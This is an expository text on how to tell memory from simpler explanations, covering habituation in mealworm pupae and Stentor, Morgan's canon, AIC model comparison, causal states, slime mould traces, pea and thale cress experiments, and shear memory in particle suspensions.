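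A trace of the shock thus lasted more than a week, although the drug had disrupted the protein synthesis that normally follows learning. This is a further reason not to define long-term memory by protein synthesis, which may do more to make a trace available to ordinary cues than to keep it. Whether the drugged mice remembered the shock depends on which inputs we allow. The trace made a large difference when the input was light but no noticeable difference when it was the cage, the only one of the two that a mouse would meet outside a laboratory. It seems best to say that, until someone restored the spines, each mouse carried a record of the shock that only an experimenter could use.

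## When the evidence requires a memory and when a simpler explanation will do

In most organisms, investigators cannot label the cells that were active during an event and reactivate them a week later. They may know only that a response changed after the event. A memory could explain the change, but so could tired muscles, a less sensitive sense organ, an injury, growth, or something the event left behind in the surroundings.

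### Why a response gets weaker

*Habituation* is a form of learning in which an animal gradually stops responding to a stimulus that continues or repeats. By definition, a decline in response doesn't count as habituation if tired muscles or adapted sense organs account for it, so anyone who studies habituation has to distinguish learning from these simpler causes.

The pupa of the mealworm beetle defends itself by twisting its abdomen. Bernal-Gamboa, García-Salazar and Gámez (2021), in *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, put 52 pupae under a steady light for 13 minutes, and their abdominal contractions became less frequent. Each of four groups of 13 then received a different treatment.

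| Next treatment | Contractions in its first minute, compared with the last minute of light |
|---|---|
| The same light without a break | No significant change |
| An hour in the dark, then the same light | More |
| A flashing light at once | More |
| Vibration at once, without light | Many more |

The pupae still twisted vigorously when they felt the vibration, so tired muscles don't explain the decline. Their recovery after an hour in the dark makes a lasting injury unlikely. But adapted light receptors would also recover in the dark, and their adaptation wouldn't affect the response to vibration. Only the flashing light tests for adaptation, because it acts on the same receptors as the steady light.

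Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues conclude that neither fatigue nor adaptation can explain their results. The evidence against adaptation seems weaker than the evidence against fatigue.

In the first minute after the change, the group under the flashing light did not differ significantly from the group kept under the steady light. Receptors that have adapted to a steady light may also still respond to changes in brightness, and this light flashed about ten times a second. A dimmer steady light would be a stricter test, because a less sensitive receptor should respond to it even more weakly, so a stronger response would have to come from something else.

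An older test is *dishabituation*. The experimenter briefly presents a different stimulus and then returns to the original one. If the response to the original stimulus is strong again, tired muscles are a poor explanation, since the interruption gave them no rest. But the interruption may only have aroused the animal, so it responds more to everything for a while. *Auditory habituation to simple tones* notes that the revised criteria for habituation put more weight on whether the decline is specific to the stimulus. In that study the two tests gave different results. Adults' brain responses to a repeated tone weakened, and a tone of another frequency produced a stronger response, but the response to the original tone did not recover significantly afterwards.

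Ruling out growth or changed surroundings requires other controls. To check for growth, the experimenter can test animals of the same age that never received the stimulus. To check the surroundings, she can put an untreated animal in the used box. The trace is in the box if that animal also shows the changed response.

The pupae responded again after an hour, so this experiment is no evidence of long-term memory. A better sign is a response that declines faster after several rounds of stimulation and recovery. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies this to an animal that works for a reward in one session a day. Its response rate should fall faster within the fifth session than within the first. Tiredness from the day before should have worn off by then, so something else must have lasted overnight. But the animal is also four days older, so the experimenter should compare it with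 another of the same age in its first session.

A simple store is enough to produce many of these patterns. The model in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* has a read-out population, which responds to the stimulus, and a storage population, which grows as the stimulus repeats. The response declines with repetition, declines faster when the stimuli are closer together, and recovers after a long enough pause. The model doesn't show that an animal with the same pattern must have such a store.

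### Morgan's canon

Controls often leave more than one explanation possible. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, known as *Morgan's canon*. It forbids us to attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if a faculty lower on the psychological scale could explain it.

Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what worked, which explains the behavior without crediting the dog with an understanding of latches. Even this lower explanation includes a memory, because the dog kept what it had learned. Memory is the higher faculty only when the alternative is something like fatigue or a reflex.

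The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick points out in *Against Morgan's Canon* that the canon is ambiguous. When both explanations fit, it could mean that we should accept the lower one, or only that we should not accept the higher one. On the first reading, we would conclude that the pupae's receptors had adapted, and on the second, we would admit that we don't know why the response declined. Fitzpatrick finds both uses in Morgan's writings. The entry on simplicity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that Morgan meant us to deny that the higher faculty is present.

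The usual justification is that people are too ready to see human-like minds in animals. Fitzpatrick replies that psychologists have also made the opposite mistake. In the twentieth century many of them assumed that conditioning explains all animal behaviour, although they had little direct evidence. A rule that guards against only one mistake makes the other more likely, and someone without enough evidence can stay neutral.

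Simplicity doesn't justify the canon either. Morgan thought it was generally simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as we would a person's, which the canon often forbids. Different kinds of simplicity can also conflict. If chimpanzees and people behave alike, a single higher faculty inherited from their common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than two separate mechanisms.

Others argue that lower processes are more common in nature and therefore more probable from the start. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the canon defends a limited version, that researchers who already know a species has a simple ability should rule it out as an explanation before they infer a more sophisticated one. This is sensible advice about fatigue, since muscles are known to tire, but that fact doesn't support a general preference for lower explanations.

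Morgan's own argument was evolutionary. He assumed that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Sober, a philosopher of biology, once held that the argument fails, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, call it a good argument within Morgan's framework, though they don't set out to defend the canon. Morgan's second assumption gives little reason to doubt that pupae have a memory. A pupa that stops twisting under a harmless light saves energy whether fatigue or a memory stops it, but a pupa with a memory can still react to danger.

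Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a principle he calls *Evidentialism*, which says that we should accept an explanation only if the evidence gives us a reason to prefer it to the alternatives, whether higher or lower. Under this principle, the claim that the pupae's receptors adapted needs evidence just as much as the claim that the pupae habituated.

### Scoring two models

Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, considers whether probability theory could justify Morgan's canon. An animal can't be more likely to have both a lower and a higher faculty than to have the lower one, just as a basket can't be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. But no evidence could reverse that order, whereas Morgan thought that evidence sometimes justifies attributing a higher faculty. If the rival claims are instead "exactly one apple" and "exactly two", we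 need to know something about baskets to judge which is more likely, because probability theory alone doesn't rank them.

Sober recommends asking which model will best predict new data. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the data we already have. We can usually raise it by adding adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, but the model may then fit accidents that won't happen again. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved, under fairly general assumptions, how to correct for this. If $L$ is the highest likelihood a model can reach and $k$ is its number of parameters, the *Akaike Information Criterion* is

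$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

and the model with the lower score should predict better. (Sober writes it as $\ln L - k$, which differs only by a factor of $-2$.)

Suppose an organism responds in 40 of 50 trials after a certain event and in 10 of 50 trials without it, and the present input is the same every time. A memoryless model must give all 100 trials the same probability of a response. The best value is $50/100 = 0.5$, so

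$$\ln L = 100 \ln 0.5 \approx -69.3, \qquad \text{AIC} \approx 2 + 138.6 = 140.6.$$

In the rival model, the event sets a stored bit to 1, and the probability of a response depends on the bit. The best values are 0.8 after the event and 0.2 without it. The 40 responses after the event and the 40 failures to respond without it then each have probability 0.8, and the other 20 outcomes each have probability 0.2. Therefore

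$$\ln L = 80 \ln 0.8 + 20 \ln 0.2 \approx -50.0, \qquad \text{AIC} \approx 4 + 100.1 = 104.1.$$

The model with the stored bit scores much better. An extra parameter has to raise $\ln L$ by more than 1 to be worth including, and this one raises it by about 19. If the organism had responded 27 times after the event and 23 times without it, the rise would have been only 0.3, and the memoryless model would have had the better score, 140.6 against 142.0. Under Morgan's canon, we should prefer the lower explanation if it is possible, but the canon doesn't specify how badly that explanation may fit before we give it up.

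Sober's other criticism is that the canon ranks kinds of parameters, while AIC depends only on how many there are. A hypothesis with an additional inner state can therefore count as simpler. Suppose a shock, a loud noise and a puff of air each raise the response rate from 20 to 80 per cent. A sceptic could blame sore skin after the shock, ringing ears after the noise and irritated eyes after the puff of air. That model needs six parameters, a separate pair of probabilities for each event. If all three events set the same stored bit, two parameters are enough, and if both models fit equally well, the second model's AIC is lower by 8. Sober makes the same comparison for experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee chose between pieces of food that a dominant one might or might not have seen. A model that refers to what the subordinate believes the dominant has seen needs two parameters, while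 his sample model without such beliefs needs six.

AIC estimates how well a model will predict, not whether it is true. Sober notes that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. The result also depends on how we pool the data. If the 40 responses in 50 trials came from ten animals with five trials each, and eight animals always responded while two never did, a single probability of 0.8 would not describe any of them.

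### A damaged sensor with the same score

Perhaps the event only damaged the sensor that detects the present stimulus, by wearing away a covering that normally muffles it. An intact sensor triggers the response with probability 0.2, and a damaged one with probability 0.8. This model also has two parameters and gives every trial the same probability as the stored-bit model does, so its AIC is also 104.1. More trials of the same kind would never distinguish the two models.

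The event caused lasting damage that changes later responses. On the broadest definitions, this damage is a memory, much like a hole in a punched card. The comparison of scores is evidence against only one hypothesis, that the response depends on the present input alone, and it doesn't show where the difference lies.

The investigator can intervene to tell a damaged sensor from a stored bit. If she stimulates the nerve behind the sensor, the sensor's condition no longer matters, so the damaged-sensor model predicts the same response rate with and without the earlier event. A bit stored further inside should still make a difference. She could also transplant the sensor from a treated animal to an untreated one, or look for an event that reverses the change. The one-bit memory must return to 0 after write-0, but that event won't restore a worn covering.

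The frequencies don't show how reliable the store is, either. The calculation assumed that the event always sets the bit to 1 and that the organism then responds 80 per cent of the time. The rate after the event would also be 80 per cent if the event set the bit only three times in four and the organism always responded to a 1, since $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. Sober calls a model *unidentifiable* if its parameters have no single best value, and AIC can't score such a model. In the chimpanzee case, he avoids this problem by assuming that the circumstances of each experiment fully determine what the animal believes.

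### How many distinctions about the past

A comparison of scores covers only the models that somebody thought of. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, start from the possible histories instead and put two histories in the same group if they lead to the same predictions. They call each group a *causal state*. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the definition to systems that receive inputs. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ then belong to the same causal state if

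$$P(\text{future outputs} \mid h, \text{future inputs}) = P(\text{future outputs} \mid h', \text{future inputs})$$

for every possible sequence of future inputs.

We can apply this to the one-bit memory without looking inside it.

| History | Output if we read now |
|---|---|
| write-1, wait | "1" |
| write-0, read, write-1, wait, wait | "1" |
| write-0, wait | "0" |
| write-1, write-0, read | "0" |
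| wait, wait | "0" or "1" |

The first two histories differ in length and content, but no future input could reveal which occurred, so they belong to the same causal state. The same is true of the next two. Only the last write matters, so there is one causal state for each row of the machine's table.

The last history contains no write or read, so we can't yet say which state the machine is in. This history belongs to a third causal state, which we leave for good at the first write or read. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such states *transient* and describes them as the effort needed to synchronise with the states that recur.

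Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that, for the processes they consider, no other set of states of the same size or smaller predicts the future as well as the causal states. The number of causal states is therefore the number of groups of histories a predictor must tell apart. A memoryless system has one causal state. The bucket of sand has two, like the latch, but it groups the histories differently. Reading the sand leaves it in the "yes" state, so the history "twist for no, read" belongs in the same group as "twist for yes".

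Shalizi and Crutchfield also measure the average amount of memory in bits, which they call *statistical complexity*:

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of being in causal state $i$. If both writes are equally common, the one-bit memory scores 1 bit. If nine writes in ten are write-1, it scores 0.47 bits, although the device is the same. For a system with inputs, the number of causal states is thus a better guide to what the system can keep.

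Causal states describe what the behaviour requires, and the box may contain more than that. The sealed box with a latch has a single causal state if the input is the button's position, because its lamp is lit only while somebody holds the button down. Adding an idle tape recorder to the one-bit memory doesn't add a state either, because no output depends on the tape.

Despite the name, causal states need not identify causes. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use an extremely weak notion of causality, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. The stored bit and the damaged sensor have the same two causal states, and only an intervention on the parts can distinguish them. However, if the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which trials include the event, the difference between the two groups of histories does show that the event has an effect. The definition also assumes exact probabilities.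 In a real experiment, the investigator has to estimate them and then decide whether a small difference between two histories justifies another state.

### Seeing the whole physical state

Physics seems to make memory unnecessary. If we knew the complete microscopic state of a mouse and its cage, we could in principle predict what the mouse will do, or at least the probabilities. We wouldn't need to know anything about last week, because any past event that still matters has left a trace in that state.

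The psychiatrist Ross Ashby discussed a simpler case of this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. A calculator produces a 1 or a 2 depending on how a tape is magnetised at a certain point. The magnetisation depends on whether an operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape predicts the output from it without referring to the past, while one who can't see it needs to know what the operator did and insists that the machine has a memory. Ashby held that the two observers are talking about different systems, one with the tape and one without. He concluded that memory is "a relation between a system and an observer", a concept people use when they can't see part of the system.

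Ashby is right that the second observer infers a memory because she can't see the tape. But the first observer, who can see it, has found the memory rather than shown that the machine lacks one. She can check that closing the switch magnetises the tape, that the magnetisation lasts, and that reversing it changes the output, regardless of what the second observer can see. Ashby's conclusion follows only if having a memory means that nobody could predict the system without mentioning its past. If a memory is a state through which the past affects later responses, a complete physical description of the machine includes its memory, even if it doesn't use the word.

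The formal condition $I(E; S \mid X) > 0$ requires the stored state $S$ to carry information about the event $E$ that the present input $X$ doesn't provide. A claim about memory therefore presupposes a description that separates the system's state from its inputs, which come from outside it. The magnetisation of the tape isn't an input to the calculator in the way that pressing a key is. The objection goes wrong by taking $X$ to be the complete state of the world. $X$ then includes $S$, so $S$ can add nothing and the condition fails for every system.

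Memory is relative to the description someone chooses, but it isn't subjective, because an experiment can still prove them wrong. The larger risk is that they can choose too freely, since almost any object, measured finely enough, responds to something in a way that depends on its past. A stone cracked by last winter's frost, for example, rings slightly differently when we tap it. So saying that a thing "has a memory" is uninformative unless we also say which event it keeps a trace of, which response that event affects, and after how long.

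Ashby gives another example that does specify these. A dog rushes to a corner and cringes when a car goes past, and its owner explains that a car ran it over six months ago. The owner could still be wrong, because the dog may have cringed at cars before the accident, or the accident may have injured its ears so that any loud noise hurts. The owner could test for the ear injury by letting a car roll past with its engine off and seeing whether the dog still runs.

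## Memory claims in cells, slime moulds, plants and materials

The questions we asked about the dog also apply to a slime mould. With very simple organisms and materials, however, we need to check more carefully whether the trace is in the surroundings rather than the organism, and whether anything in the system ever responds to it.

### Paramecia and a baited wire

A paramecium is a single cell that eats bacteria. In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported that she had trained paramecia to approach a wire. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes her experiments and the dispute that followed. Gelber dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria first on every third trial. When she later dipped in a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before the training. The number didn't rise in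 a group without training, or in a group that had been exposed only to clean wires.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the coated wire had probably left bacteria in the fluid, so the cells gathered where there was food. He found many bacteria near the wire after training, but few farther away. Gelber replied that she had stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her training and got the same result, but the response disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously before one more test.

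Jensen's explanation predicts this, but Gershman and colleagues offer another. Stirring spread the bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer indicated where food was. Animals also stop responding to a signal when the reward is just as common without it, though the cells would have had to learn this very quickly. The stirring itself may also have disrupted the cells' behaviour. The psychologist James McConnell remarked that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze immediately after being shaken.

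Two of Gelber's other results are difficult to explain by leftover food. Trained cells didn't approach the wire in the dark, although they should still have been able to detect bacteria. Cells also still responded three hours after spaced training, but not after the same training without long breaks, even though the unspaced training should have left at least as much food. Exchanging the fluids would test the explanation directly. If trained cells approach a clean wire in fresh fluid, the trace is in the cells, and if untrained cells approach it in the used fluid, the trace is in the fluid.

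Other experiments on single cells had similar problems. Paramecia in a narrow tube got faster at escaping downwards over repeated trials, as though they had learned that this brought relief. But when Hinkle and Wood tried the task with another single-celled organism, *Stentor*, the cells swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top.

In a 1979 experiment, paramecia learned to avoid a vibration that came with an electric shock. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that, in what seems to be the same experiment, the shocks may just have made the cells more responsive to everything. But according to Gershman and colleagues, the experimenters also gave some cells shocks and vibrations at unrelated times, and those cells did not learn to avoid the vibration. If the shocks had made cells more responsive to everything, these cells should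 have avoided it too, so this seems better evidence than the wire experiment.

Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber demonstrated conditioning convincingly. Her controls show that the wire alone wasn't responsible, but it's fairer to call the result disputed until someone exchanges the fluids.

### A cell that stops flinching

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell, about a millimetre long, that anchors itself in ponds. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted an irritating dye at one species, *Stentor roeselii*. The cell first bent away, then reversed its hairlike cilia to push the dye off, and finally contracted. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) recounts that when the cell emerged half a minute later into more dye, it contracted at once. A replication in the 1960s failed, but the researchers had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*. In 2019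 a team using *S. roeselii* confirmed the sequence of responses. Half a minute is too short to count as long-term memory, but the cell's response didn't depend only on the dye present at the time.

*Stentor coeruleus* contracts when something jolts it, and habituates by contracting less often if the jolts continue. It habituates faster in a second session, a pattern called *potentiation*. This looks like a memory of the first session, but the cell may just have started the second session still partly habituated.

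*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a 2026 preprint from Harvard, separates these explanations by plotting how fast a cell is habituating against how likely it is to contract at that moment. Suppose a cell responds to half of all jolts both midway through the first session and at the start of the second. If it has only partially recovered, it is in the same condition at both points, and the second session should follow the same course as the first did from its midpoint. In the data, the two curves don't coincide. One reviewer, who had suspected incomplete recovery in earlier work, found this result very strong.

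In terms of causal states, these are two histories with the same present response but different futures, so the cell must carry something that its current response rate doesn't show. The researchers are less certain how long this lasts, and told the reviewers they would leave their claims about the decay of potentiation more open.

Another group studied what the trace consists of. According to UCSF's *No brain required* (2026), a machine jolted the cells once a minute until they stopped contracting. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that cycloheximide and puromycin, drugs that block protein production, made *Stentor* habituate faster, though such drugs usually impair memory in animals. The researchers propose that each jolt lets calcium into the cell, where it activates an enzyme, CaMKII, that adds chemical tags to existing proteins. The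 tags may make the cell's touch receptors less sensitive.

A drug that weakened the cells would also reduce the number of contractions, so the result depends on showing that treated cells still contract normally at the start or when the jolt is stronger. It is also uncertain where the memory is stored. UCSF states that the cells store memories by modifying proteins, but that scientists are still trying to understand how. If the tags make the receptors less sensitive, *Stentor* resembles the damaged sensor in the comparison of models, except that the change is reversible and useful to the cell.

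UCSF also reports that when a habituated *Stentor* divides, its daughter cells are habituated too. The usual reason for not counting inherited traits as memories is weaker here, because each daughter consists largely of material that was in the parent during the jolts.

Doan, Theroux and colleagues have since written a preprint on associative learning (learning that one stimulus predicts another) in *Stentor coeruleus*. Gershman, a co-author, told Refractor that there had been no evidence of this in *Stentor* and that the evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial. The preprint had not yet passed peer review.

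### How little habituation requires

Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, designed a genetic circuit for a bacterium that would habituate to a chemical signal. They simulated the circuit but did not build it. The signal switches on two proteins, an output $G$, which glows, and a repressor $I$, which reduces the production of $G$. If $A$ is the strength of activation, between 0 and 1, their equations are

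$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \alpha A - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{\beta A}{1 + I^2} - \lambda G.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the cell makes the two proteins, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set how fast the proteins disappear. In the simulated example, $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$, and a pulse of signal arrives every 10 units of time. Between pulses, almost all of the output disappears, but about 90 per cent of the repressor remains, so the repressor builds up. When $I$ reaches 3, the cell makes the output at a tenth of its full rate.

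The store is a repressor protein that decays a hundred times more slowly than the output. If the pulses stop, 37 per cent of the repressor is left after 100 time units and less than a hundredth of a per cent after 1,000. Habituation therefore requires a trace that outlasts the response, but nothing has to actively maintain that trace. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) cites studies of habituation in a fungus, in hormone-secreting cells, and in devices made of nickel oxide or of memristors, which are components whose electrical resistance depends on past current.

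Pla-Mauri and Solé also designed a circuit that reproduces the *spacing effect*, in which training has longer-lasting results when there are breaks between sessions. This effect is central to a recent claim about human cells.

### Kidney cells and the spacing effect

In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues used two human cell lines, one from kidney and one of immature nerve cells. They added a gene for a glowing protein, controlled by a stretch of DNA that also helps to switch on genes for memory in neurons. They then exposed the cells to a chemical that imitates the signals a neuron receives during learning. Some cells received four short pulses with ten-minute breaks between them, and others received a single pulse as long as the four combined.

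The single long pulse switched the gene on less strongly than the spaced pulses, according to *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a post about the study. Quanta Magazine reports that the cells glowed for more than a day after the spaced pulses. The glowing protein breaks down quickly, so the cells must have kept making it. When the researchers blocked either ERK or CREB, two proteins in the signalling pathway, the difference between spaced and massed pulses disappeared.

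The comparison is well designed, because both groups received the same total exposure and differed only in its timing. The cells' state a day later thus carried information about a past event that their present surroundings did not. But the experiment did not include a read, since nobody gave the cells a new stimulus on the second day to see whether the earlier pattern changed their response. The glow was the continuing effect of the pulses, and it carried information about them just as a bell that is still ringing carries information about when someone struck it.

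Kukushkin rejects the word "metaphorical" for this kind of memory. He says in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just discovered memory processes in non-brain cells* that it is literally the same process as in neurons. He also thinks defining memory by behaviour is arbitrary. Suppose we shock a sea slug so that it later withdraws more strongly, and then remove everything except its neurons. The neurons can't withdraw, but it would be odd to say that the memory has gone.

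Kukushkin is right that a memory doesn't need muscles. But the slug's isolated neurons would presumably still respond differently to a new electrical stimulus, and that response is a read-out. The kidney cells may have one too, though the experiment didn't test for it. An experimenter could wait until the glow fades, give both groups an identical weak pulse and see whether they respond differently. Samuel Gershman goes further and told Quanta Magazine that even a footprint is a memory, which would remove the distinction between a memory and a record.

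A shared spacing effect is also weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since Pla-Mauri and Solé obtained the effect from a few bacterial genes. The evidence that the same proteins, ERK and CREB, are involved supports Kukushkin's claim better.

### Salt and tubes in a slime mould

*Physarum polycephalum*, the slime mould in most of these studies, is a single yellow cell with millions of nuclei. It can spread over an area larger than a dinner plate. Its body is a network of tubes through which fluid flows back and forth every few minutes.

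Slime moulds normally hesitate to cross a surface that contains a bitter or salty substance, even to reach food. In 2016 Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour found that the moulds stopped hesitating after several days of such crossings, but hesitated again after two days without the substance. Moulds that had habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. Fatigue can't explain the habituation, because the crossings got faster and fatigue would have slowed them.

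Boussard and colleagues (2019) looked for the physical trace of habituation in slime moulds. They trained the moulds with salt for six days and then dried them into a dormant form. The moulds were still habituated when revived a month later. Chemical analysis showed that they had absorbed sodium during training and kept it while dormant. The researchers then made untrained moulds absorb sodium for two hours, and these behaved as if they had been trained. Boussard and colleagues suggest that the sodium is a "circulating memory".

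The forced absorption resembles the mimicry test for memory traces in animals, because it produces the supposed trace without the six days of training. The evidence would be even stronger if removing the sodium from trained moulds brought their reluctance back. Vogel and Dussutour also got a positive result on the transplant test in a separate experiment. They let habituated moulds fuse with untrained ones for a few hours, then separated them, and found that the untrained ones had become habituated too.

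A mould full of salt may well just be less sensitive to outside salt, much as cool water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water. This would still count as memory under the working list, because the past event left a lasting state that changes a later response. But the mould retains only which substance it absorbed, and perhaps how much. A month of retention is also less impressive than it sounds, because almost nothing happens in a dormant mould. Relative to the mould's response time, the two days or less for which an active mould stays habituated may be longer than the dormant mould's month.

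Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, have since modelled habituation in *Physarum*.

Kramar and Alim (2021) studied a different trace in the same organism, one left by the location of food. When part of the network touches food, the nearby tubes widen and others shrink. They propose that the food makes the mould release a substance that softens the tube walls. The substance is still unidentified, but it may be calcium or ATP, a molecule that supplies energy. The flow carries the substance through the network, and tubes that receive a lot of it widen. Wider tubes carry more fluid, so they carry more of the substance the next time something triggers its release. The old location of the food therefore affects where the mould later moves.

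Here the mould reads its own store, since the tubes that hold the trace also move its body. But the evidence comes from observing the network and fitting a model to it. The corresponding intervention would be to narrow a wide tube, or widen a narrow one, with no food present, and see whether the mould changes course. The trace isn't dormant either, because fluid constantly flows through the tubes. This matters more for whether we can separate the store from the read-out, a problem that also arises with synapses, than for whether the mould has a memory.

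### Is the trail a memory?

In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues tested whether *Physarum*'s tendency to avoid its own slime helps it find its way. They put each mould in a dish with a sugar source behind a U-shaped barrier, so that moving straight towards the sugar led into a dead end. Within five days, 23 of 24 moulds reached the sugar on clean gel, but only 8 of 24 did on gel that the researchers had already covered with slime so that a mould's own trail made no difference.

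If the moulds in the second group kept any trace of their route inside their bodies, they still had it. Since two-thirds of them failed, any such trace was a poor substitute for the trail. However, some of the difference between the groups might be because the mould generally avoids slime, which covered all the ground in the second dish.

Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, argue that the trail is the mould's own spatial memory, even though the trail is non-living and outside the mould's body. They regard it as an example of *extended cognition*, the view that things outside an organism can be part of its cognitive processes, and as a possible evolutionary precursor of internal spatial memory. The mould makes the trail, the trail shows where the mould has been, and the mould's later movements depend on it. If a robot marked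 the floor and avoided its own marks, we would probably count the marks as part of how it keeps track of its route.

On the other view, the trail is just a mark that the mould reacts to, like any unpleasant surface. A mould that has never been in a dish avoids slime that a genetically identical mould left there, so its reaction doesn't depend on its own past. It also avoids ground that a starved mould has explored but prefers ground that a well-fed one has explored, so it seems to be responding to the condition of the mould that left the trail rather than remembering where it has been itself.

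The two views differ on where the system's boundary lies. In the formal condition $I(E; S \mid X) > 0$, where $E$ is the mould's earlier path, the slime can belong either to the present input $X$ or to the stored state $S$. The condition clearly holds only if the slime belongs to $S$, and covering the ground with slime is then an intervention on the store.

So the mould together with its trail has a spatial memory, but Reid's experiment doesn't show that the mould alone has one. The two claims predict different things. If we move the mould to a clean dish of the same shape, it should lose everything the trail gave it, whereas a mouse would keep its memory of a shock if we moved it. If we instead replace the mould with an identical one, the replacement should avoid the old route almost as well. The objection from other moulds' trails is therefore correct about the body, but it doesn't rule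 out a memory in the larger system, just as a notebook is part of its owner's record-keeping even though somebody else could read it or forge an entry.

### Peas and winter cold

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings can learn by association. Each seedling grew inside a Y-shaped tube. For three days, a fan blew from one arm of the tube before a blue light shone. The light came from the same arm as the fan in one group and from the opposite arm in the other. On the test day, the fan blew without the light, and the seedlings had to grow into one of the arms. If they had learned the association, seedlings in the first group should grow towards the fan and those in the second group away from it.

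Roughly two-thirds of the seedlings grew as predicted. Because the two groups had to respond to the wind in opposite ways, a simple effect of wind on growth can't explain the result. Untrained seedlings grew towards the side where the light had last been, regardless of the fan. That is also an effect of the past, but it could have occurred because their stems were already bending that way.

In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, scored by someone who did not know how each had been trained. The fan had no such effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Part of the disagreement is about the untrained plants, which grew less reliably towards where the light had last been in Markel's set-up than in the original.

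How surprising the original result is depends heavily on the baseline. If untrained seedlings always grow towards the last light, it is remarkable that two-thirds of the trained ones don't. But if untrained seedlings go either way at random, 20 out of 30 trained seedlings growing in the predicted direction is much less remarkable, since a fair coin gives 20 or more heads in 30 tosses about one time in twenty. Gagliano's group can therefore say that Markel didn't recreate the behaviour that learning was supposed to overcome. Markel's result still counts against the claim, because an effect that only one laboratory obtains, under conditions others can't reproduce, may depend on something in that laboratory. The claim needs a replication that first establishes the baseline and then has the plants scored by someone who doesn't know how each was trained.

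Plants have at least one much better established memory, which involves no association. Many varieties of thale cress, a small weed often used in laboratories, flower only after a long winter. The gene *FLC* prevents flowering, and weeks of cold switch it off. It stays off after the weather warms, through many cell divisions, and resets in the next generation. The gene is either on or off in any one cell, so each cell stores something close to one bit. A longer winter switches the gene off in more cells.

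Experiments with mutants test the parts separately. Plants without a working *FLC* gene flower early without any cold, as if they had been through a winter. In plants that lack the protein VRN2, cold switches the gene off as usual, but the gene comes back on in the warmth and the plants flower late. The first mutation is like fixing a stored bit at one value, and the second is like letting the bit be written but not kept. Unlike in the pea case, researchers have identified the trace and intervened on it, and the claim of memory doesn't depend on whether plants can learn.

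### What a suspension keeps

Physicists can store a number in a mixture of small particles and thick liquid. They *shear* the mixture by sliding one side back and forth relative to the other, always by the same amount, which is the number stored. The particles move with the liquid and return to where they started, unless they collide, in which case they end up in new positions. After enough cycles, the particles reach an arrangement in which none collide when the mixture is sheared by that amount, and the mixture then returns to the same state after every cycle.

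An experimenter reads the amplitude by shearing the mixture by gradually increasing amounts and checking after each cycle whether the particles have returned to their starting positions. Nearly all of them return until the shear goes just above the training amplitude, when many do not. The stored number is the amplitude at which movement suddenly increases.

In a simplified model of this process, each pair of neighbouring particles has a random threshold between 0 and 1 and collides if the amplitude exceeds it. A collision gives the pair a new random threshold. At an amplitude of 0.4, 40 per cent of pairs collide in the first cycle. After five cycles, only $0.4^6$, or about 0.4 per cent, still have a threshold below 0.4. In the sweep, almost no pairs collide up to 0.4, but about 17 per cent collide at 0.5. Some of their new thresholds fall below 0.4, so sweeping past the stored value of 0.4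 damages the memory. Shearing at 0.6 for long enough erases it completely, and a later sweep then produces no collisions until 0.6.

The mixture can also hold two amplitudes for a while. Suppose each round of training consists of one cycle at 0.6 followed by several at 0.3. After $n$ rounds, the fraction of pairs with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6 is about

$$0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^n.$$

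After one round, the share of pairs left with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6 is 26 per cent. A sweep then shows some movement from 0.3 and much more from 0.6, so we can read both amplitudes. After ten rounds the share is about 0.01 per cent, and the smaller amplitude is no longer visible, although the training still includes it. Random disturbances prevent this by constantly giving pairs new thresholds, so some always remain between the two values. Keim and Nagel found in simulations in 2011 that noise preserves several memories in this way, and with Paulsen they confirmed it in a real suspension in 2014.

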